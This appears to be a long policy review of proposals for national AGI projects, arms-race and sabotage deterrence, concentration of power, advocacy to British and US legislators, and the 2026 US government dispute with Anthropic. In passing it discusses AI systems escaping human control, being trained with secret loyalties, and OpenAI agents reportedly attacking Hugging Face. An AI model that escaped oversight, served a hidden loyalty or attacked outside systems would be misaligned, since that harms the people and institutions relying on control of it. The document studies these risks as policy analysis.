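The first risk is war. If China expected an American project to make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished. It might use hackers or conventional missiles and hope the war stayed small. In one war game about such a race, the players who fell behind regularly went to war. America could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not understand the technology, but then America would have nobody to race. China might be unable to tell how far the project had got, but a project that needed so much electricity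 and construction would be hard to hide. Or China might think it could win, but if it had a good chance of winning, the race would be too close to leave America any spare time for safety.

If China can steal the research from an American AGI project, the project helps China keep up, but if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

Even if the project avoided war, its makers might lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it more likely and more harmful. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would be extremely dangerous. The AI would also probably have to improve very fast to get so far ahead, perhaps by doing its own research, and methods that controlled a weaker system might not work on it. A race would add to the risk by moving researchers and chips from safety to capability.

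The remaining danger arises if the project succeeds and the system stays under human control. Whoever controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as the country had over its rivals. The head of a company, the project's director or a faction in the security agencies might hold that control, and any of them could use it to stage a coup and end the democracy the project was meant to defend. Because a race would require speed and secrecy, the public would have had no say in how the system worked or who could use it.

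This is a strong argument for an official who already believes that superintelligence wins wars, because it starts from the official's own reasons for racing. But others may reject its assumptions. The political scientist James Fearon, in another paper in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, because an attacker could not rehearse destroying a whole arsenal, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and keep systems off computer networks. If Fearon is right, winning the race would bring no decisive advantage, and a rival would have much less reason to bomb the leader's data centres.

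Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that governments act on what they believe. A leader who wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralise his nuclear weapons might attack as readily as one who was right. Advocates who persuade both American and Chinese leaders that AGI will be decisive could therefore make war more likely even if the claim is false.

### How much trust restraint requires

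Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. People who favour racing often assume that a government would break any agreement to hold back. That would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, which the table applies to the United States and China. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

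| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **The United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *t* be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Holding back is worth 10*t* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + *t*. Holding back is better when 10*t* is greater than 1 + *t*, so when *t* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back even if it thinks China will probably cheat.

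But the amount of trust needed depends heavily on the payoffs. In the table, a country that holds back alone does only one point worse than it would in a race, even though the argument's premise is that it would be at its rival's mercy. If being left behind is worth −20 instead of 0, the United States needs to be about 72 percent sure that China will also hold back. If winning the race alone is worth 12 instead of 2, no amount of trust is enough, because the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

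Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, meant to show why a government might race, also demands more trust. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China builds the system, which it considers just as bad, so it races. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90 percent sure that China would not build the system. The example leaves out war and coups, and if these raised the total risk of racing to 40 percent, 60 percent trust would be enough. An official who fears only China will therefore demand near certainty before agreeing to stop, but he could accept much weaker assurances if he also feared the American project.

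Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could provide enough assurance. Satellites can detect very large data centres, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could supply further evidence. Arms control often fails because inspections that prove a country's compliance also reveal its military secrets. According to earlier work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, inspections work best when a weapon is easy to tell from civilian technology and the rest of the economy does not depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman believe a superintelligence project would meet both.

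Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful in their contribution to Kreps and colleagues. They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors would have to look deep into both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that keeps military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware. Katzke and Futerman answer that a treaty need not cover all AI. But companies also build enormous data centres to train ordinary commercial models, and an inspector could not easily tell from the building how advanced a model its owner intended to train. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be harder still if developers could train superintelligence across many sites or with much less computing power.

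### Sabotage and speed

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on threats more than trust. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than accept that rival's dominance. It could begin with spying, then secretly disrupt model training, then openly attack data centres with computer viruses or, in the end, missiles. Knowing this, each government would see little point in trying to get superintelligence first. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. On this view, a Manhattan Project for AI is a mistake because rivals would notice it and respond.

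The threat can fail if progress comes so suddenly that a rival notices too late to act, or if officials misread ordinary progress as an attempt at dominance and attack a harmless project. Mueller also notes that a government cannot credibly threaten to punish secret sabotage if it may never learn who was responsible. He suggests that governments should harden their facilities and reassure rivals, perhaps by sharing technology, as well as threatening retaliation. But hardening makes sabotage less effective, and the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors depends on sabotage being effective. A single national site would be an easier target than a dozen commercial ones, so a state project might strengthen deterrence between rivals while putting its own staff in more danger.

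Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks that building AGI faster could make relations between states more stable. She and her colleagues argue that the long period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments know that something powerful is coming but not how close their rivals are. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly unsure of each other between 1945 and 1962, and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is even harder to observe than missiles, because much of the progress is hidden in software and data. Faster and more visible development would shorten the dangerous period. AGI might then help governments forecast how a blockade or sanctions would affect a rival, making them less likely to go to war by mistake.

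Kreps's argument depends on openness, which a secret government project would remove. She assumes governments can see enough of each other's test results and computing power to follow each other's progress, and she accepts that a country which hides its work might gain an advantage over one that doesn't. She also expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so speeding up could shorten a long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, speeding up would shorten that period only slightly and leave less time for safety tests. Better forecasts might also help an aggressor choose the best moment to attack.

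### Concentration of power

Forethought's greatest concern is who would control a single project. Competing laboratories have the expertise to spot each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems, which gives other people access to advanced AI. A single project would not face this pressure and could keep its best model for itself. It would also work more closely with the president, who can monitor one project much more easily than five.

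A small group inside a single government-run project might give the AI a secret loyalty, training it to serve particular people while it appears to serve everyone. Fewer independent experts would be able to discover this than if there were several projects. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improved itself quickly enough, the first successful project might become a world government in practice, without anyone having chosen it.

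Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised AGI project less dangerous if one happens, without saying whether a government should centralise development. She says the project's leaders should keep checking whether they are on track to control systems more intelligent than people, stay willing to give up rapid development if it looks unsafe, and plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI. She introduces these as four priorities but names only three. She then proposes seven safety features, based on interviews with experts.

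| Safety feature | What the project would do | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Make technical staff report dangerous capabilities, and protect those who dissent | Leaders learn of a danger too late |
| Pause protocols | Stop work at set risk levels, and require proof of safety before each new stage | Loss of control under pressure to race |
| Board oversight | Let technical experts with powers from Congress block major decisions | Reckless or unchecked leaders |
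| Audit and risk monitoring | Have separate teams check safety work and estimate the chance of catastrophe | Managers underestimate their own risks |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for attacks, theft and internal power grabs | War, stolen weights and coups |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries obey an agreement | Racing between states |
| Automated research plan | Limit what AI researchers may do, with more oversight as research speeds up | AI progress that people can no longer follow |

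Under some of the proposals, technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power used in training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

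These features deal better with accidents than with leaders who want power for themselves. Only one mentions a power grab from inside the project, and it leaves the planning to a division of that same project. The board would have legal authority but might have to enforce it against people who controlled the country's most powerful technology. Forethought asks what would stop such a project from ignoring the checks once it was powerful. The head of a single project could also hoard its best model without worrying about rivals, whereas a company that did so might lose customers.

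Forethought suggests compromises that avoid some of this danger. A state project might train only the basic models and test their safety, then share slightly weaker versions with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Alternatively, several companies could continue to develop AI but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Either arrangement would leave other organisations with strong AI and people who understood it. But it would also give more people a chance to steal or misuse the technology.

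### Could a government run it?

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in March 2026 that America would lose the technological race if it nationalised its AI companies. According to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), he objected because the state has limited capacity to organise the work, not for ideological reasons. Officials can stop a model far more easily than they can build one. That June, for example, a single export order led Anthropic to withdraw a model from everybody, as Cowen notes in *A Dangerous Turn in AI*.

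American governments have run difficult projects well, though. The Manhattan Project built large plants for three different ways of enriching uranium before it finished testing them. Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 Covid vaccine programme, backed several vaccines at once and paid for production before regulators approved any. Its leaders had emergency powers and could make most decisions without asking permission. But private companies developed and made the vaccines, so the programme's success is better evidence that the state can fund and coordinate such work than that it should own the laboratories.

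The freedom that made these projects fast would also be dangerous in an AGI project. Hastings-Woodhouse's board, audits and checkpoints require managers to ask permission. A government that removed them might build AGI more quickly, but it would lose much of the safety that was supposed to justify taking over. If it kept them, it might fall behind less cautious rivals.

Chessen and Martell would rather copy the Apollo programme, which took Americans to the moon in 1969, than the Manhattan Project. Each used about 0.4 percent of national income a year, the equivalent of $100 billion today, but Apollo was civilian and public. Under their plan, the government would help small firms and public services use AI, pay for research that companies neglect, expand electricity production and fund safety work. They argue that AGI will be useful in many fields and that a country gains more by applying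 it widely than by inventing it first. Their plan would concentrate much less power than a secret laboratory, but it would do less to prevent theft or racing, because companies would keep developing the most capable models and Apollo was itself part of a race with the Soviet Union.

The government would also have to replace the income that companies earn from customers. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that a company recovers a large part of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Investors build $100 billion data centres because they expect to sell AI services around the world. If officials kept the best models secret or allowed only a few companies to use them, taxpayers would have to cover much of that cost.

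Forethought disputes that AGI development will end up in one project anyway. Training may become so expensive that only a few companies can afford it, but if it cost $100 billion and the market for AGI were worth $250 billion, two companies could split the market equally and both make a profit. One company might still pull far ahead once AI could do AI research. The government could prevent this by requiring the leader to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with less than a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Officials will want to be involved for national security reasons, but they can do this through contracts and partnerships rather than a single project.

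Soft nationalisation could still have much the same result as a takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody outside the government's project could train a leading model. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this, especially without the support of Congress or the courts.

A government takeover might also come too late to do much to reduce the number of projects. Officials may not want control until they have seen an AI that can do most jobs, and if that AI can also do research, other developers may be only months behind. Officials would have more time if AI could do ordinary work several years before it could do research, and if research required vastly more chips than ordinary work. They could use those years to take control of most of the world's computing power.

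### Staff as a check on the state

Aschenbrenner expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and form the core of the state's project. Those researchers could limit what the government did with the project. Even a president who commandeered data centres could not easily force researchers to have good ideas, and those who thought he was building a tool for a coup could resign, work slowly or warn the public.

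Leaving would only help if enough researchers did it together. When Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, work on the bomb continued. AI researchers today are in a stronger position because they can move to a competing company. A single Western project would remove that option, particularly if it also controlled the chips. Secrecy rules would also make it harder for researchers to tell the public why they had left.

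Automation could remove most of the remaining check, which is the staff's ability to resign. Suppose half of a project's researchers quit. The project would lose half its output if people did all the research, but only 2.5 percent if AI did 95 percent of it and the remaining staff could supervise the machines. AGI in Aschenbrenner's sense is an AI that can do this research, so the government would need the staff's cooperation to build it but could manage with far fewer staff afterwards.

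The state would still need people who could check whether the automated researchers were following instructions. If the most worried experts had resigned, those who stayed might be less likely to notice a system escaping their control. The limits on automated research that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would keep more people involved, but a government in a race would be tempted to relax those limits. Katzke and Futerman suggest that superintelligence should itself refuse to break moral or constitutional rules, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. But in a secret state project, the officials in charge would decide which orders it could refuse.

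## Briefing legislators in Britain and the United States

A government that wants to build AGI, or to stop companies from building it, will eventually need money or a law from its legislature. Legislators are also easier to study than generals or civil servants, because they make speeches and sign public statements. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, began briefing British legislators in the autumn of 2024 and counted how many would openly support its campaign. Others have counted the members of the US Congress who talk about AGI.

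### How ControlAI gets a meeting

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work there, describes the early months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She first looked for members with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began emailing members who had shown none. More of them accepted a 45-minute briefing than she had expected. If an office didn't reply, she wrote again, because a busy office tends to deal with whatever is at the top of its inbox. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask which colleague to see next.

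She found that 80 to 85 percent of members were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional chatbot use. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper house, have no staff at all. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. A parliamentarian assured her that if a company built something too dangerous, its board would stop it.

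Two people from ControlAI usually attend, and they begin with the 2023 statement on extinction. The member reads the list of signatories, which includes the heads of the leading AI companies. García Martínez asks why these people are worried, then explains that engineers train an AI system on large amounts of data rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software, and that even they understand little of how the result works. Some members had assumed that a system would deceive its users only if a programmer had told it to.

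Members sometimes suspect that the companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors. She answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions to do the same. She also brings newspaper articles and polls, because members want to know whether their constituents care. In a poll ControlAI ran with YouGov, 87 percent of British respondents supported requiring developers to prove a system is safe before releasing it.

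Then she asks for something. A member once interrupted her halfway through to say that he could go home very aware of the problem and still not know what to do about it. Since then, she has mentioned the next steps earlier in the conversation.

### What members signed

ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a short statement, which García Martínez prints in her second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Signatories first say that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They then praise specialised AI, warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. When ControlAI showed the text to several MPs and staff, they all told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything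 containing the word "extinction".

They were wrong, and by May 2025 one in three of the members she had briefed publicly supported the statement. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, all but 14 of them to members in person, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. The first ten were the hardest to get because nobody wanted to go first. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to their colleagues.

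*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by the forum user lgonza and a co-writer, gives the latest detailed count, which is 125 supporters and more than 160 meetings as of 5 May 2026. Of the 125, 32 sit in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which gives them no vote at Westminster. The other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7 percent, had signed. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the total at more than 125.

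About 48.5 percent of the members who had not already signed did so after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce fewer than 80 signatures, so several dozen supporters probably signed by email or before their meeting. The rate is also a poor guide to how an average MP would respond, because a member who agrees to spend 45 minutes on AI risk is probably more open to the argument than one who ignores the email.

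A signature is limited evidence that a member believes in AGI. The statement gives no date, so a member could sign it without expecting superintelligence this century. Its first sentence only reports what others have said. The sentence on security comes closest to expressing a belief in loss of control, but a member who mainly feared a Chinese superintelligence could also agree with it.

Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign with ControlAI, told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI, because the country is falling behind. It would also mean the government formally recognising superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails. These aims are compatible, because a country can fund useful AI and still forbid superintelligence.

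Early supporters signed a statement that omitted several policies ControlAI wanted. García Martínez listed these in comments under her 2025 post: an independent regulator, a ban on developing superintelligence, and licences for training any model with more than 10^25 calculations. Leicht uses that threshold as an example of a demand that dated quickly. García Martínez says the conversations moved towards a ban as members came to understand the problem.

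### Have officials simply not heard the case?

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, thinks that most officials do nothing about superintelligence because nobody has told them about it. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), he divides an advocate's work into getting attention, giving information, persuading people to care, and getting them to act. He says ControlAI has practically skipped the persuasion because people who learn that they might die already care. He repeats his 2023 complaint that many people who fear extinction avoid saying so, and adds that technical projects give them an excuse.

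There is plenty of evidence that officials and their advisers rarely discuss it. *The current bottleneck is political will*, by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, reports a search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. About a third mentioned "cyber", but only 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned a takeover. A reader pointed out that about 7 percent raised loss of control in some form, so the keyword search missed some of the concern.

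But some officials have heard the case and still not acted on it. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, would be catastrophic. García Martínez, who quotes him in her briefings, wrote that the government was still concentrating on growth and public services. Dean Ball came back from an AI summit in Delhi with a different explanation, which was that people in global policy circles had heard of AGI but thought it impolite to mention because they took it for an American imperial idea.

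The head of CeSIA describes four levels that a policymaker can reach:

| Level | What the policymaker does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Knows that serious people think there is a big problem |
| 1 | Believes that AI could cause an existential catastrophe |
| 2 | Actively works to prevent one |
| 3 | Keeps working on it when it is costly or when nobody else will |

His typical meeting with a senior policymaker starts below Level 0. Congress is further along, and 40 current members, or about 7 percent, have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. He places these discussions at Level 0 or 1 and counts roughly three members at Level 3. He also says the number of members discussing the subject has doubled about every five and a half months since early 2023, when it was a handful. That rate is inconsistent with a total of 40, because it would have multiplied the number more than a hundredfold by mid-2026.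 If the handful was five, the number has doubled about every 14 months.

Signing ControlAI's statement puts a member at Level 0 and perhaps Level 1. One of Alfour's critics counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters Alfour had in February 2026, and searched for what five of them, chosen at random, had said about AI. One had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and the effect of data centres on the climate. Another critic thought that attention and information might be enough to get legislators to sign a vague statement, but that a law that stops companies from making a lot of money would require real persuasion.

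The head of CeSIA also doubts that persuasion is easy. He cites research on door-to-door canvassing in which a ten-minute conversation, the most effective method known, shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. He expects almost nothing from a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff, and wants several independent people to repeat the message. This is compatible with ControlAI's results, because a member can decide in 45 minutes to sign something with little downside for her, but would need more than that to prioritise AI over housing or hospitals.

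Alfour can fairly claim that the direct approach works quickly. lgonza and the co-writer compare ControlAI's campaign with eight other British ones. Zero Hour, which wants a new climate and nature law, won the support of 246 MPs and peers in five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI won 93 in 16 months, or about 70 a year. It had roughly three people working on Parliament, and its subject was much less familiar. But the writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which supplied some of the figures, and they chose the comparisons. The most successful campaign on their list, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, collected 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion and ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

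### A hearing on China

ControlAI's American operation is much smaller, with little more than one full-time person. By May 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices. But some members were already discussing AGI in public before that work had properly started.

In June 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which studies competition with China, held a hearing on AI. Mark Beall, who had argued a month earlier that nobody could win a race to AGI, testified. According to *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (Abby Babby, 2025), the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened with a clip from the *Matrix* films in which the hero fights an army of identical agents. He compared the agents to an AGI that had turned on humanity.

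Krishnamoorthi then announced a bill that would require AGI to share human values and obey the law. He said AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it's safe", as Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked about loss of control "by any nation-state, including our own".

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also took the technology seriously. He asked about AI that automates AI research, and was concerned about the danger of letting China get it first. Outside the hearing, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has put this view more bluntly, saying that if America falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison." This view is a reason to release an American system early, whereas Krishnamoorthi would hold it back.

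Seth Moulton, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what America's adversaries might do with AI. He wanted cooperation, but the reason he gave was the danger from other countries. Herd predicted that officials would notice the power of AGI and miss the danger. He was only partly right about this committee, because several members raised both.

Beall's testimony clearly made an impression on some members. Tokuda cited it when she called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, suspected that what they had heard had "scared the hell out of" many members. But that fear may fade within months as other issues take their attention. In the same weeks, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The House had already passed it by a single vote as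 part of a huge budget bill, and the Senate removed it the week after the testimony. Members had many other reasons to vote for or against the budget, so the House vote is weak evidence of their views on AI.

### Scoring every member's statements

A hearing reveals the views of only those members who attend and speak. *What Washington Says About AGI* describes an attempt to cover every member. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. Another, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to all of humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views. The writer plotted these scores against a measure of how liberal or conservative each member is. Repeating the whole process would cost about $300.

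The search found no substantial quotations for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the writer left them out of the charts. Few of the remaining members took AGI seriously in public, and those who did came from both parties. Democrats received most of the highest scores on the risk to humanity. Most members who spoke about AI brought up China, and the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to care only about China.

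The post names 21 members who take AGI seriously and adds a few words about each one's concerns. Sorted by those descriptions, they divide like this:

| Concern | Democrats and Bernie Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, at least to some degree | 10 | 4 |
| Only or mainly losing a race to China | 1 | 6 |

A third of the members who believed in AGI worried mainly about coming second, and nearly all of those were Republicans. The numbers are small and the labels are one person's judgment. The post describes one of the four Republicans in the top row as only "maybe" worried about safety, and its verdict on Tokuda rests on very few statements. Still, the table suggests that an advocate who convinces a member that AGI is coming cannot predict what the member will want to do about it, although the member's party is some guide.

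The method can go wrong at several points. A member with no quotations may have strong opinions but no reason to publish them, while the search finds plenty from a member who talks constantly. The search model made at least one small error in a quotation. When the scoring model is unsure, the method averages the possible scores, which can give a misleading result. If the model gives a 60 percent chance to a score of 90 and a 40 percent chance to a score of 30, the member gets 66, a score the model gave no chance. Scores on the China scale bunch together because a member who names China as one reason among several should get 50, and only a member with no other reason gets 100.

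Charts can also mislead. The writer thought the members of Congress most worried about humanity might come from the two political extremes. A reader replied that Congress has few moderates, so most of the worried members would sit towards one end or the other even if worry had nothing to do with ideology.

Another reader, who had recently started working in policy, warned that some of the politicians who describe a problem best are also the closest to special interests. The survey did not cover votes, and a member can sincerely say that AI worries him yet vote against every bill on the subject, because each has some flaw he can point to.

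### Extinction or everyday harms

ControlAI leads with the risk of extinction. AlgorithmWatch fears that such warnings distract from harms that AI is already causing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a similar concern in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, and then answered questions about their worries. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

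The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both extinction and nearer harms. They do not settle AlgorithmWatch's complaint, which is about how officials spend their limited time. They also do not show whether talking about jobs and deepfakes makes people forget about extinction, as Leicht fears.

The case for starting with everyday concerns is that they move more people to act. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research group, published a trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Transformer quotes John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to the public. Extinction is his own main concern, but he thinks advocates must "take side roads" to reach it, such as parents' worries about their children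 and the concerns of people living near new data centres.

Members of Parliament seem to respond differently from the public, perhaps because ControlAI gets 45 minutes of their attention and can show them who signed the 2023 statement. Its attempt to put public pressure on members over extinction risk has had modest results. People on its British mailing list have sent them more than 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-writer credit those emails with five to ten signatures.

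Raising narrower AI issues may also fail to lead politicians to consider AGI. García Martínez says that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt the existing law and try to understand AI better. But the head of CeSIA had less success after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computers that the company withheld it from general release. The announcement helped him to discuss cybersecurity with ministers' advisers, but they did not move on to broader questions about AI, and some asked whether it was all hype.

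ControlAI itself once campaigned on a side issue, deepfakes. One commenter on Alfour's essay found the campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour rejected the charge.

### From signatures to votes

By the spring of 2026 some of ControlAI's supporters had done more than sign a statement. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January, one on an international moratorium. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it. The sponsors spent time on the subject and put their names to a specific power, which is better evidence of belief than signing a general statement. By early May the Commons had not considered the amendment.

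Sobel later introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that bills from individual members very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Two American bills with the same aim were still in committee in early November (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). None of these measures has been put to a vote, so nobody can check whether the members who signed or spoke would vote for them.

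In Britain the government also controls most of what Parliament votes on. Forty-six MPs can make ministers answer questions, but they are too few to force them to act. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza and the co-writer.

Even when a leader adopts the advocates' view, the briefings may not be the reason. In November 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, but Burnham cited the government's own AI Security Institute (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). The OpenAI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face that July had also given him reason to worry, without advocates having to explain the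 danger.

ControlAI could learn more about its influence by choosing at random which legislators to invite next, since it has not yet approached all of them in the countries where it works. Comparing the later speeches and votes of those it invited with those of members it had not yet invited would show whether briefings change what legislators do or mostly reach those who would have done the same anyway.

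## Two US government actions against Anthropic in 2026

The US executive branch acted against Anthropic twice without waiting for a new law, while legislators were deciding whether to sign statements about AI. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon tried to make the company drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude, and punished it for refusing. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Between the two actions, officials who had mocked AI safety began planning to review powerful models before release.

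### The contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of their later dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin sets out the facts that neither side disputed. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon used a special version of the model called Claude Gov. The terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model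 and had no technical means of enforcing these bans.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. From December, Amodei exchanged draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

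Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble this scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical for defence but thought current models too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but it had not accepted.

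The Pentagon held that commanders should decide, within the law, how to use what they buy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of a model the forces depend on. The worry is reasonable, because an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier's lawyers. But the two limits were narrow, and Amodei said that, as far as he knew, they had not slowed the forces' adoption of Claude.

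### The ultimatum and the ban

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable, but that many other suppliers had never raised them. He ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

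Amodei refused two days later. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Democratic senators Warren and Kim objected in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the Act to respond to emergencies and protect national security. According to Lawfare, by the day of the deadline the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act in favour of something more dramatic.

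At 3:47 p.m., before the 5 p.m. deadline, Trump posted a message calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out, and he threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that supplied the military from using Claude to run its payroll.

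Agencies began obeying the president the same day, when the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Treasury announced on the Monday that it was ending all its use of Claude, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that relied on Anthropic's models.

The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March and was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the letter covered only customers' use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. He promised to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition. He also apologised for a leaked message to his staff that dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's own Pentagon deal as "safety theater". He had written it within hours of the ban and the news of that deal.

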